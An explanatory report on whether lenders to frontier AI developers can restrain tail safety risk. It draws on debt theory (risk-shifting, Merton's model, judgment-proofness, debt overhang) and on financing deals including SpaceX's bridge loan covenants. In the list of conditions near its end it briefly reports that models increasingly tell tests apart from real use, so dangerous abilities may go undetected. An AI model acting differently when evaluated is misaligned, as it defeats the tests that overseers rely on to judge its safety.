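# Lenders and debt financing as a check on frontier AI developers' risk

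## Who lends to AI developers and what a lender can demand

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The chips, buildings and electricity for these models cost more than most companies can pay out of income. Some developers have borrowed to cover the cost, and the companies that supply them with computing power have borrowed much more.

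A lender gets back only the loan and the interest, however well a risky plan turns out, and may lose most of the money if the plan fails. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in, and they keep whatever is left after the debt is repaid, so they may accept a gamble that a lender would refuse.

Tail safety risk is a small chance that a developer's AI causes very large harm, much of it to people who have no contract with the developer. Lenders want to be repaid, which gives them a reason to care about this risk only where harm to outsiders would cost the borrower money, for example through a lawsuit or a government order to shut a model down. In those cases, borrowing from lenders who dislike gambles might make a developer more careful.

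### How a loan differs from a share

Suppose a company borrows $100 million for a year at 8%, so it owes $108 million at the end. One plan will certainly leave the company worth $130 million. Another has an equal chance of leaving it worth $220 million or $20 million. The second plan is worse overall because it averages only $120 million. Yet it raises the shareholders' average payoff from $22 million to $56 million, while cutting the lender's from $108 million to $64 million.

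In a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral take its value, other creditors share what remains, and shareholders usually get nothing until the creditors have been paid.

Lenders, unlike shareholders, do not get a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed on the stock market, gives one vote to each ordinary Class A share. A company that the seven co-founders set up holds 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and against a stated public purpose. Lenders have no role in this structure. Their rights come from the loan contract, and while the borrower keeps to it, they have no say over what the company builds or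 releases.

Some lenders to AI developers are partly in the position of shareholders. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares, and these notes are now becoming nonvoting stock. A lender holding such notes gains if the company is exceptionally successful, so it has less reason than an ordinary lender to object to a gamble.

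### The lender's four tools

A lender can refuse to lend, raise the price, attach conditions, or take collateral.

A lender's refusal matters only if the borrower needs that lender's money, and refusing can cost a bank more than the lost interest. In July 2026 Bank of America gave OpenAI a $520 million credit line, its first loan to the company. The bank was also hoping for advisory roles in OpenAI's and Anthropic's initial public offerings, Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). Offerings of that size can bring banks hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. A bank in this position gains from the borrower's success through those fees rather than through the loan.

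Lenders price a borrower's risk through the credit spread, the extra interest they charge over a safe benchmark. Traders also buy and sell insurance against default, called credit default swaps, which cost more when default seems more likely. In late November 2025, Fortune (2025) cited Deutsche Bank figures that put the annual cost of this insurance at 1.04% of the insured debt for the software company Oracle and about 6.4% for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Extra interest compensates the lender for bearing risk, but it reduces the risk only if the borrower would rather change its behavior than pay.

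Lenders set conditions through covenants, which are promises the borrower makes in the loan agreement. Some require the borrower to do something, such as deliver audited accounts. Others forbid something, such as pledging the same property to another lender, or require the borrower to keep a financial measure within a limit, such as debt below a set multiple of earnings. A serious enough breach is an event of default, which under the agreement entitles lenders to demand early repayment or seize collateral. That gives them some say in the company's decisions. Lenders seldom want to run the company or sell it off, so they often waive the breach in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter conditions.

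Many clauses apply only when an event has a "material adverse effect", meaning serious damage to the borrower's business or to its ability to pay. An accident that hurts many people but leaves the borrower able to pay could therefore fail to trigger them.

Collateral is property the lender can seize and sell after a default. Lenders to AI projects often want it kept apart from the rest of a company's business, so the parties set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns the assets and owes the debt. CoreWeave uses a series of SPVs, and one of them, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, is the borrower in CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) of May 15.

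Lenders may also ask for a backstop, a third party's promise to cover a shortfall. In October 2025 TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, sold $3.2 billion of bonds to build a data center in New York State that Fluidstack, a small cloud company, was to lease. Google promised to pay a termination fee or take over the leases if Fluidstack failed, and received rights to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf, according to *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a survey of such deals by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The bonds were still rated BB and Ba2, below the investment grade (BBB- or Baa3 and above) that many insurers and bond funds require. Because of the backstop, lenders have more reason to study Google and less reason to study Fluidstack or its customers.

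### Where the money is

Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Chicago's business school, mapped this debt in a working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), and gave the amounts in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. The largest channel is about $520 billion of bonds from the "hyperscalers", the five big cloud companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Bond funds, insurers and pension funds hold these bonds, which are not backed by collateral. Loans to particular data center projects add about $250 billion. Private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks, adds about $200 billion, which Hepp labels his own estimate, not an observed total. Infrastructure and asset-backed securities account for about $60 billion. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets.

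If the channels do not overlap, they add up to about $1.07 trillion, nearly half of it in hyperscaler bonds. The total leaves out loans and guarantees from chipmakers, which Hepp could not measure reliably. It also leaves out about $675 billion of hyperscaler leases that are signed but have not yet begun.

The amounts are also growing fast. Hyperscalers sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and they passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. The credit analysts Gorbounov and Amdekar (2026) found that AI infrastructure companies with no rating, or a rating below investment grade, had raised more than $107 billion by early May 2026. That is three times Hepp's figure for specialist computing companies, though it includes data center owners and money that lenders have promised but not yet paid out. The analysts expect the seven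 largest of these companies to need over $400 billion more within four years.

In Hepp's illustration of a severe reassessment of AI's prospects, shares of AI-linked companies lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, while lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion, about 1% as much. The first loan losses fall mainly on private credit funds, and so on the pension plans and endowments that invest in them. Banks tend to take losses later, and their direct exposure is small. Chicago Fed researchers estimate that the average bank's lending to AI-adjacent industries equals about 0.8% of its assets. The banks that arrange a loan may therefore not be the first to lose on it or have the most at stake.

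This scenario involves weak demand for computing, not an accident. Hepp mentions one safety-related trigger, a proposal by US lawmakers in July 2026 to let the government shut down the most powerful models. A lender could care about the proposal without caring about the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Who signs the loan

A covenant binds the company that signs it, and the companies that do most of the borrowing are often not the ones that decide how to test or release a model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, xAI is now owned by SpaceX, a much larger borrower, so anyone lending to SpaceX as a whole is lending to a rocket company as well as an AI developer.

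| Borrower | Examples | Where repayment comes from | Does the borrower make safety decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer itself | Anthropic, through its bank credit line; SpaceX, with xAI | The company's own cash and revenue | Yes |
| An SPV that buys chips and leases them to a developer | Vehicles that serve Anthropic and xAI | The developer's rent, then sale of the chips, then any backstop | No; it owns chips and collects rent |
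| A specialist cloud company | CoreWeave | Customers' contracts and the chips | No; it supplies computing |
| A large company building for others | Oracle, for OpenAI | Oracle's whole business, including OpenAI's payments | Not for OpenAI's models; it supplies computing |
| A technology group with ample cash flow | Meta, Alphabet | The income of the whole group | Yes, for its own models |

The debts in the middle rows run to tens of billions of dollars. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created the vehicle that serves Anthropic in June 2026, and it raised $35 billion of debt with a backstop from the chipmaker Broadcom. A similar company borrowed roughly $12.5 billion to buy chips for xAI's Colossus 2 data center, and CoreWeave's subsidiaries have borrowed $18.8 billion, according to press reports that Smalera (2026) gathered in *OpenAI* for the share-trading firm Augment. Oracle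 set out to raise $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026, with $20 billion to $25 billion expected from bonds, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up*. In November it said its OpenAI contract was fully funded after it raised a final $20 billion, about half of it debt, according to Faisal (2026), in *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*.

Meta and Alphabet make safety decisions, but their lenders have little leverage over them. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, days after a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) borrowed about $27 billion for Hyperion, Meta's data center campus in Louisiana. Quinn Emanuel points out that the SPV's loans do not appear as a liability on Meta's balance sheet. Investors who object to how Meta tests its models can decline to buy its bonds, but a company that can sell that much debt within a month is unlikely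 to need their money.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic owe

OpenAI has borrowed little in its own name. In October 2024 banks gave it a $4 billion revolving credit facility, a credit line that a company can draw, repay and draw again. The line ran for three years and required no collateral, NBC New York reported. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 31 that the banks had expanded it to about $4.7 billion and that the company had drawn none of it. On the same day it closed a $122 billion sale of shares. The company's accounts for that date reportedly show no debt, though Smalera got this from someone else's account of The Information's reporting. A credit line from Bank of America then raised the credit available to OpenAI above $5 billion, about 4% of what the March share sale brought in. In November 2026 OpenAI reportedly raised more money by selling another $11 billion of shares, according to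 Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

OpenAI's partners and investors owe the debt. *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports about $100 billion of bonds and loans tied to OpenAI. In September 2026 the Japanese investment group SoftBank took a two-year, $11.9 billion loan from around 20 banks toward its funding of OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). OpenAI's own obligations are contracts to buy computing, reportedly worth about $665 billion, which aren't loans but also commit it to fixed payments.

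Anthropic has borrowed more directly. Its first large credit line, in May 2025, was for $2.5 billion over five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025). By September 2026 it was finalizing one of $15 billion, according to a Reuters report in Outlook Business, *Anthropic’s IPO is now expected to begin marketing in mid-October*. Broadcom, a supplier, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips, at 9% interest, or 13% on notes issued during a period of breach, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Broadcom needs repayment like any lender, but it also profits when Anthropic uses more chips.

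Anthropic hardly depends on its banks. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had about $131 billion on hand in late October. The next month Anthropic (2026) closed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion. If a bank made its credit line conditional on slower model releases, Anthropic could do without the credit. The bank would have more leverage if share prices fell so far that Anthropic couldn't raise new equity, since the company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

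### Five safety decisions

Whether lenders restrain tail safety risk comes down to whether they change what developers do at five points.

1. **Testing before release.** The developer decides how long to look for dangerous abilities or behavior, and how much access to give outside evaluators.
2. **Delaying or withholding a model.** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it broadly. Its researchers had used the model to find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.
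3. **Containing and monitoring agents.** Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the developer chooses what they can reach and who or what watches them.
4. **Reporting incidents.** A developer can tell regulators, customers and the public about a failure promptly, late or never.
5. **Pausing development.** This means stopping the training of more capable models for a time, at the price of revenue and perhaps of the company's lead.

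A loan term matters for safety if it would change one of these decisions before anyone gets hurt. A clause that lets the lender demand early repayment after a disaster may protect the lender without helping the victims, unless the prospect of repayment makes the developer more careful beforehand. Lenders can also reduce safety, because withholding a finished model forgoes income and a lender waiting for interest may prefer that the developer sell it.

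A pause is probably the hardest thing for a lender to demand, because even a developer that presents itself as safety-minded is reluctant to pause alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic accepts evaluators embedded in the company but would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too.

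## What theory says lenders and shareholders want

According to the economic theory of debt, lenders have good reason to oppose some gambles that shareholders favor, but less reason to stop gambles whose losses fall mostly on people who are not party to the loan.

### Risk-shifting

In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described an owner who borrows before choosing between two projects. The projects cost the same and have the same average payoff, but one has a much wider spread of outcomes. If the owner promises lenders the steadier project, sells them bonds at a price that reflects the promise, and then switches to the riskier one, the bonds lose value and the owner's stake gains the same amount. Economists use the term risk-shifting for taking gambles whose gains go to shareholders and whose losses fall largely on lenders. Jensen and Meckling compare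 it to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a very small stake of their own.

Switching can pay even when the riskier project is worse overall. Let V be the value of the whole company, B the value of its debt and S the value of its shares, with 1 for the steadier project and 2 for the riskier one. Since V = S + B,

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

Shareholders gain whatever the lenders lose, minus the value that the switch destroys. In the earlier example of a company that owed $108 million, switching to the gamble cost the lender $44 million and destroyed $10 million of the company's total value, so shareholders gained $34 million.

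Lenders who expect the gamble will charge for it. To still average $108 million, a lender must ask for $196 million, because half the time it will get only $20 million. Shareholders then average $12 million, instead of the $22 million they would have averaged if they could have convinced the lender that they would choose the safe plan. They therefore bear the $10 million loss from the gamble themselves. Jensen and Meckling conclude that the owner bears such costs as long as lenders anticipate them, and so has a reason to accept covenants that rule the gamble out.

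This is the best theoretical argument for lenders as a check on risk, but it applies only when the gamble lowers the company's total value. Releasing a powerful model early might well make a developer worth more on average, while most of the possible harm falls on other people.

### Shares as an option

In *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, Merton (1974) showed how to calculate the effect of volatility in a company's value on what its debt is worth. A company's shares work like a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. When the debt falls due, shareholders can in effect buy the company from its lenders by repaying what it owes, or walk away if the company is worth less than that. Greater volatility makes the shares more valuable, because shareholders keep the extra gains while lenders bear the extra losses.

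Crouhy, Galai and Wiener (2019), in *Contingent Claims Analysis in Corporate Finance*, write Merton's formula for the value of the shares as

S = V × N(d₁) − F × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V ÷ (F × e^(−rT))) + σ²T ÷ 2] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here V is the value of the company's assets, F is the debt due in T years, r is the safe interest rate, and σ is the volatility of the return on the assets. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The debt is worth V − S, the value of the assets minus the value of the shares. This equals the value of a safe bond minus the value of a put option (a right to sell at a fixed price), because the lender has in effect given shareholders the right to hand over the company instead of paying the debt.

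If a company has assets worth 100 and a debt of 40 due in one year, and the interest rate is zero, the debt is worth 39.99 at a volatility of 30% and 38.99 at 60%. Doubling the volatility costs the lender only about 1. The formula's probability of default rises from about 0.2% to 11%, but after a default the lender would still recover about three quarters of the debt on average. If the company owed 90 instead of 40, the same doubling would cost the lender about 10.7. So a lender has much more reason to worry about volatility when a company's debt is close to the value of its assets.

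The formula leaves out sudden large losses, which matter most for tail safety risk. Fischer, Kampl and Wöckl (2019), in *On the Valuation and Analysis of Risky Debt*, note that the company in Merton's model has a single debt and can default only on the day the debt falls due. Its assets also gain and lose value gradually, whereas a severe AI accident could destroy much of a developer's value in a day. A 1% chance of losing everything within the year would reduce the value of the debt of 40 by about 0.4. That is less than half the loss from doubling the ordinary volatility, so a lender with limited time might sensibly study sales forecasts before safety tests.

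Crouhy and colleagues also describe an extension of the model in which a "safety covenant" lets lenders take over the company once its assets fall below a set level. "Safety" here means the safety of the loan. Such a clause protects lenders against a slow decline, but a developer could look prosperous until the day of an accident.

### A gamble that harms outsiders

Suppose a developer owes 40, in billions of dollars if a unit helps. With a safe plan it will certainly be worth 100. With a risky plan it has a 90% chance of being worth 130. Otherwise it ends up worth nothing, and people outside the company suffer harm of 500 for which nobody compensates them. The average results are:

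| | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 60 | 81 |
| Lender | 40 | 36 |
| People outside the contract | 0 | −50 |
| Society as a whole | 100 | 67 |

The lender objects to the risky plan, as society would. But the lender can make up for the risk by asking for a repayment of about 44.4, since 90% of 44.4 is 40. Shareholders then average 77, still well above 60. Both the lender and the shareholders are satisfied, but outsiders face the same danger as before.

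A lender could make shareholders prefer the safe plan by charging more than 63.3 for the risky plan and still charging 40 for the safe one, but any other lender could profitably fund the risky plan for 45. A covenant forbidding the risky plan would have a similar problem. The ban would save the lender 4 and cost shareholders 21, so shareholders could pay the lender to waive it and still gain.

In this example, even a developer with no debt would choose the risky plan, because it raises the company's average value from 100 to 117. The next table shows how likely disaster must be before the safe plan looks better, depending on whose losses count.

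| Whose gains and losses count | Safe plan is better if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|
| Shareholders only, with the debt fixed at 40 | 33% |
| Shareholders and lender together | 23% |
| Everyone, if the harm to outsiders is 500 | 4.8% |
| Everyone, if the harm to outsiders is 5,000 | 0.6% |

With the debt fixed at 40, shareholders will tolerate a 33% chance of disaster. If the lender and shareholders strike the bargain that is best for them jointly, the limit drops to 23%, the same as for a developer without debt. This bargain can undo the extra risk-taking that debt creates, but it doesn't lower the limit further, toward 4.8%. A lender with a veto that it could not accept payment to waive would refuse any chance of disaster, because the safe plan is certain to repay its 40.

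Convertible debt, such as Amazon's notes from Anthropic, weakens even the lender's first objection. Crouhy and colleagues report that well-designed convertible debt can reduce the conflict between lenders and shareholders. Suppose the lender in the example could swap its debt for 40% of the company. It would still get 40 from the safe plan, but it would get 46.8 on average from the risky plan, so it would prefer the risky one. This removes a conflict between investors, but it also means that everyone else loses a lender who might have objected to the risk.

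### Harm larger than the company's assets

If the harm to outsiders is 5,000 instead of 500, the risky plan's average result for society falls from 67 to −383. The lender's expected loss is still 4 and the shareholders still average 81, because neither can lose more than they have in the company.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how being judgment-proof affects the precautions a company takes. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can't pay the rest. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

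In Shavell's model, x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it would cause. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x) × h. A company that has assets y smaller than h, and cares only about its average payoff, instead minimizes x + p(x) × y. Suppose a developer has assets of 130 and could cause harm of 5,000. It will stop spending on care once spending 1 more would lower the probability of an accident by less than about 0.8 percentage points. Given the full harm, it should continue until spending 1 more lowers the probability by only 0.02 points.

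A lender does not close this gap, because the money it might lose is already part of the 130. Collateral can move the lender's interests further from the victims'. If chips worth 40 survive an accident and are the lender's collateral, the lender can recover everything it is owed while victims with unpaid claims get nothing from the chips.

Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence rules, which make a company pay only if it took too little care. Because proper care frees the company from liability, it can have enough reason to be careful even when its assets fall short of the possible harm. But courts need to know what proper care is. As of February 2026, most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so courts had few settled standards to apply.

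Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI developers. He lists judgment-proofness, financial distress and the hope of a government rescue among the forces that can make companies careless, and argues that insurers could correct some of them if the law required developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in that conclusion. But insurers have one advantage over lenders as a check on risk. A liability insurer pays victims' claims, so a worse accident costs it more, up to the policy limit, whereas a lender loses at most its loan and the interest, however many people the accident hurts.

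Lawmakers can also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out some companies that ought to operate. He adds that insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe how careful the company is, but otherwise gives the company less reason to be careful.

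### How much the developer owes

If the debt is 5 instead of 40, the risky plan costs the lender only 0.5 on average, so the lender has no reason to spend more than that investigating the developer. A developer worth 100 could also easily repay 5 and borrow elsewhere.

OpenAI's bank credit is smaller still by this measure, at about 0.4% of the company's reported $1.25 trillion valuation. But the credit totals a little over $5 billion, which is enough to justify some checking by the banks. If OpenAI drew all of it and faced a 1% chance of total failure, the banks' expected loss would be about $50 million, which would pay for a good deal of expert advice. However, each bank could protect itself more cheaply by lending less or charging slightly more.

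When a company is near insolvency, its shareholders can gain from a gamble that lowers the company's average value. Suppose the developer still owes 40, and the safe plan will leave it worth only 41. A gamble has a 10% chance of making it worth 60 and a 90% chance of making it worth nothing. The gamble reduces the company's average value from 41 to 6. Shareholders still prefer it, because their average payoff rises from 1 to 2, while the lender's falls from 40 to 4.

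When a company is close to bankruptcy, its lender has strong reason to watch it closely, but its shareholders have the least to lose. Managers may be more cautious than shareholders at that point, because Jensen and Meckling note that those who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy have some incentive to avoid it. They also point out that powerful lenders could push a company into projects so safe that its total value falls. That would be bad for investors, but outsiders would benefit if those projects also carried less risk of an accident.

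### Debt as discipline

Debt may also improve management by leaving managers less money to waste. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth funding. Managers often prefer to spend this money on growth, since a bigger company gives them more power and usually more pay. They can cut a dividend, but if they miss an interest payment, lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court.

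Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. After prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies had plenty of cash and too much capacity. They kept spending on exploration that earned less than the cost of capital, and bought retailers and office-equipment makers. Later mergers left the companies with heavy debt and forced them to cut back, and shareholders gained.

This evidence concerns waste rather than accidents, and it applies to only some AI developers. Jensen expected debt to matter less for fast-growing companies that have many profitable projects and no spare cash. Such companies must keep raising money from investors, who can examine their plans each time. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description better than a technology group with an established, profitable business does. Managers who must cut spending to make interest payments may also consider safety research as dispensable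 as an unwise acquisition.

Covenants aim at risky conduct more directly. Smith and Warner (1979), in *On financial contracting*, examined how companies write debt contracts to control the conflict between bondholders and stockholders. Nash et al. (2003) explain the reasoning behind this work. A covenant can stop shareholders from reducing the company's value, but it also takes away flexibility, so the company chooses the terms that leave it worth the most. It considers harm to outsiders only if it expects to pay for that harm.

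Some covenants are also much easier to write than others. A limit on dividends or new borrowing needs only a number. Jensen and Meckling argue that covenants would have to cover most of what the company does to protect lenders completely, which would be almost impossible to spell out unless the lenders ran the company themselves. Setting rules about how long to test a model, or what an AI agent may access, would bring lenders fairly close to running an AI developer.

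### Debt overhang

Debt can also discourage a company from preventing accidents. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, Myers (1976) showed that a company with risky debt may turn down spending that would make it more valuable, because too much of the benefit would go to its lenders. Economists now call this debt overhang. In his simplest case, the company's only asset is an investment opportunity. Its shareholders invest only if the result is worth more than the cost and the debt combined, whereas without debt it would only have to be worth more than the cost.

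Myers meant this to apply to new factories and to other spending that a company can choose to skip, including maintenance, research and employee training. Safety work belongs in the same group.

Suppose a developer owes 40 and will be worth 50 if it avoids a security failure, but has a 20% chance of a failure that would wipe it out. An upgrade costing 4 would remove the danger and raise the company's expected value by 10, a net gain of 6. But 8 of that 10 would go to the lender, whose repayment becomes certain, and only 2 to the shareholders, so the shareholders will refuse if they must pay the 4. If the developer were worth 100, with the same debt and danger, its shareholders would gain 12 and would buy the upgrade. Debt overhang is therefore mainly a problem for companies in or near financial trouble.

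Myers doubted that contracts could stop companies from passing up worthwhile investments. Usually only managers can estimate what an investment is worth, and they can always find a pessimistic estimate if they don't want to invest. He wrote that no sane lawyer would draft a contract requiring managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions." The only enforceable promise he saw was to set the money aside in advance and spend it whatever happened, which would waste money if the investment later turned out badly. That drawback may matter less for safety tests that a developer ought to run in any case. Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) are more hopeful about contracts, and argue that the order in which a company must repay its lenders can ease conflicts over investment.

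### One bank or many bondholders

A single bank could get the developer to buy the security upgrade by forgiving 3 of the debt on that condition. The bank would still come out ahead, because the upgrade is worth 8 to it. Shareholders would then receive an average of 9 instead of 8, and the bank an average of 37 instead of 32.

Suppose that 100 bondholders are each owed 0.4. Forgiving one bond entirely would give shareholders only 0.4, but they need at least 2 to change their minds. Each bondholder would also prefer that the others forgive their bonds instead. Myers described the same problem among shareholders, where one who promises to put in more money later bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else.

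Bondholders also have less reason than a single bank to investigate a developer. If it costs 1 to find out whether the developer is choosing the risky plan, and knowing could save lenders 4 in total, a single bank will pay. None of 100 equal bondholders will, because each could save only 0.04. A bondholder who becomes worried can sell the bond, which protects the seller but doesn't change the developer's plans. This matters because hyperscaler bonds make up nearly half of the AI debt that Hepp counted.

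Diversified lenders have even less reason to look closely. A fund that holds the bonds of 500 companies can survive the failure of any one of them, and needs only enough interest to cover its average losses. An AI disaster could be an exception if it damaged many of the fund's other investments. If those investments bore 1% of the harm of 500, the fund would lose an extra 5. That would give it some reason to care about harm to outsiders, though it would still be tempted to leave the investigating to other funds.

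### When lenders would restrain tail safety risk

For lenders to make a developer safer, several conditions have to hold together.

1. **An accident would cost the lender money.** It might not, if collateral, a backstop or the borrower's other businesses would still cover the debt, or if nobody could make the developer pay for the harm.
2. **The lender has enough at stake to investigate.** It must also hold a large enough share of the debt to keep most of the benefit.
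3. **The lender can judge safety before anything goes wrong.** This is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, which gives lenders something to read, but a plan does not prove that a company follows it.
4. **The contract lets the lender act in time.** A clause about the developer's conduct could do this. A clause that applies only once the developer is short of money probably could not.
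5. **The developer needs this lender.** Otherwise it can repay the loan, sell shares or find someone less demanding.
6. **The lender would rather prevent the risk than accept payment for it.** This could happen if the lender had no practical way to sell its consent, or if the law made it liable for the harm. Otherwise the risky plan has to leave the lender and shareholders worse off between them, which in the example requires a chance of disaster above 23%.

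## What loan agreements with AI developers require

A lender can act before an accident only if the contract allows it. One of the most detailed public examples of such a contract is SpaceX's *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026), dated March 2, in which a group of banks agreed to lend $20 billion to SpaceX, which owns xAI. None of SpaceX's covenants in the agreement covers how xAI tests, releases or monitors its models. Some clauses could still affect those decisions, mostly when the decisions raise legal issues or affect SpaceX's ability to pay.

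### The SpaceX bridge loan

A bridge loan gives a company money until it can sell shares or longer-term debt. SpaceX took this one to replace the debts of two companies it had absorbed, xAI and the social network X, and had until September 2027 to repay it. The contract lists five debts, made up of three loans to X and one set of loans and one set of notes owed by xAI. Reuters (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing*, also counted five, but assigned two to X and three to xAI. The debt research firm Octus put the total at about $17.5 billion, roughly $5 billion of it xAI's.

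Borrowing was expensive for xAI before the merger. In mid-2025 investors charged it about 12% on fixed-rate notes and 7 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the rest, and demand was still modest, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. Those investors depended on an AI developer and a social network for repayment, while the bridge banks could also rely on SpaceX's rockets and satellites. The refinancing cut the interest cost by about half, and it gave lenders less reason to worry about how xAI behaved, since the rest of SpaceX might cover any losses.

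SpaceX probably kept the bridge loan for only about four months. On June 22, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026) announced the company's first bond sale and its plan to use the money to repay the loan in full. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) describes the same plan. Bondholders usually get fewer promises from the borrower than banks do, and no right to inspect the company. On the day of the bridge loan, SpaceX and its lenders also revised an older bank credit line in a *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver* (2026).

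Although SpaceX was the borrower, the bridge loan's terms also covered xAI. SpaceX promised to make its subsidiaries comply with most of the covenants, and X and xAI were to guarantee the loan once SpaceX drew the second part. Unlike many lenders to AI projects, the banks therefore had a contract with the company that makes the safety decisions.

### What the banks wanted to protect

The banks protected only one business by name, SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink. SpaceX promised not to sell Starlink, spin it off or license its most important technology to outsiders. Any other part of the group that brought in more than 10% of revenue had similar protection.

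The financial covenant, in section 7.06, limited SpaceX's debt to 3.75 times its earnings, or 4.25 times for a year after certain acquisitions. Reuters reported that SpaceX owed $20.07 billion on the day of the loan. If all of that debt counted, the company would need to earn about $5.4 billion a year to stay within the 3.75 limit.

AI chips come up mainly as something SpaceX might borrow against. Under one exception, its subsidiaries could raise up to $11.75 billion to pay for chips, as long as the chip lenders had no claim on SpaceX or the guarantors. A default on that borrowing would not count as a default on the bridge loan unless it had a material adverse effect. The banks limited their exposure to losses on the chips but set no conditions on how xAI used the chips.

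The banks did set rules about conduct in other areas. SpaceX promised to follow anti-bribery laws and to maintain policies designed to ensure this. If it spent the loan on bribes, the banks could demand repayment at once. SpaceX also had to state whether its operations produced hazardous waste, and whether it had received a request for information under the US law on cleaning up toxic sites. Banks can clearly write terms about harm that isn't financial. They know what a bribe or a toxic spill can cost a borrower, but no AI accident has yet given them a comparable cost to plan for.

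### How the clauses affect the five safety decisions

In the table below, "law" marks clauses that matter only if a law already requires or forbids the conduct. "Solvency" marks clauses that matter only if the conduct affects the company's finances or its ability to pay. The numbers refer to sections of the *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement*.

| Clause | Testing | Delaying or withholding a model | Containing agents | Reporting incidents | Pausing |
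|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with laws (5.13, 6.07) | Law and solvency | Law and solvency | Law and solvency | Law and solvency | Law and solvency |
| Litigation (5.06) | Solvency | Solvency | Solvency | Solvency | No effect |
| Information on request (6.02) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Direct, but only to lenders | No effect |
| Notices (6.03) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Solvency, and only to lenders | No effect |
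| Inspection (6.09) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Sales, licenses and closures (7.03) | No effect | Direct, if xAI wants to publish a model's weights | No effect | No effect | Direct, against a permanent stop |
| Change in nature of business (7.04) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Direct, if it transforms the whole group |
| Financial covenant (7.06) | Solvency | Solvency | Solvency | Solvency | Solvency |
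| Nonpayment, insolvency and unpaid judgments (8.01) | Solvency | Solvency | Solvency | Solvency | Solvency |

In the clause most relevant to pausing AI development, SpaceX promised not to "permanently suspend or cease operating a substantial portion of the business". Halting for a few months would not break this promise, and neither would permanently closing a small part of the business. But if SpaceX decided that frontier AI was too dangerous and permanently closed xAI's model development, the banks might be able to demand repayment at once. For most other broken promises, SpaceX would have 30 days after a written warning to fix the problem.

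The promise in section 7.04 not to change the nature of the business is looser, because it covers only a fundamental change in the character of the whole group. The group also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so xAI could become much more cautious or reckless without coming near that limit.

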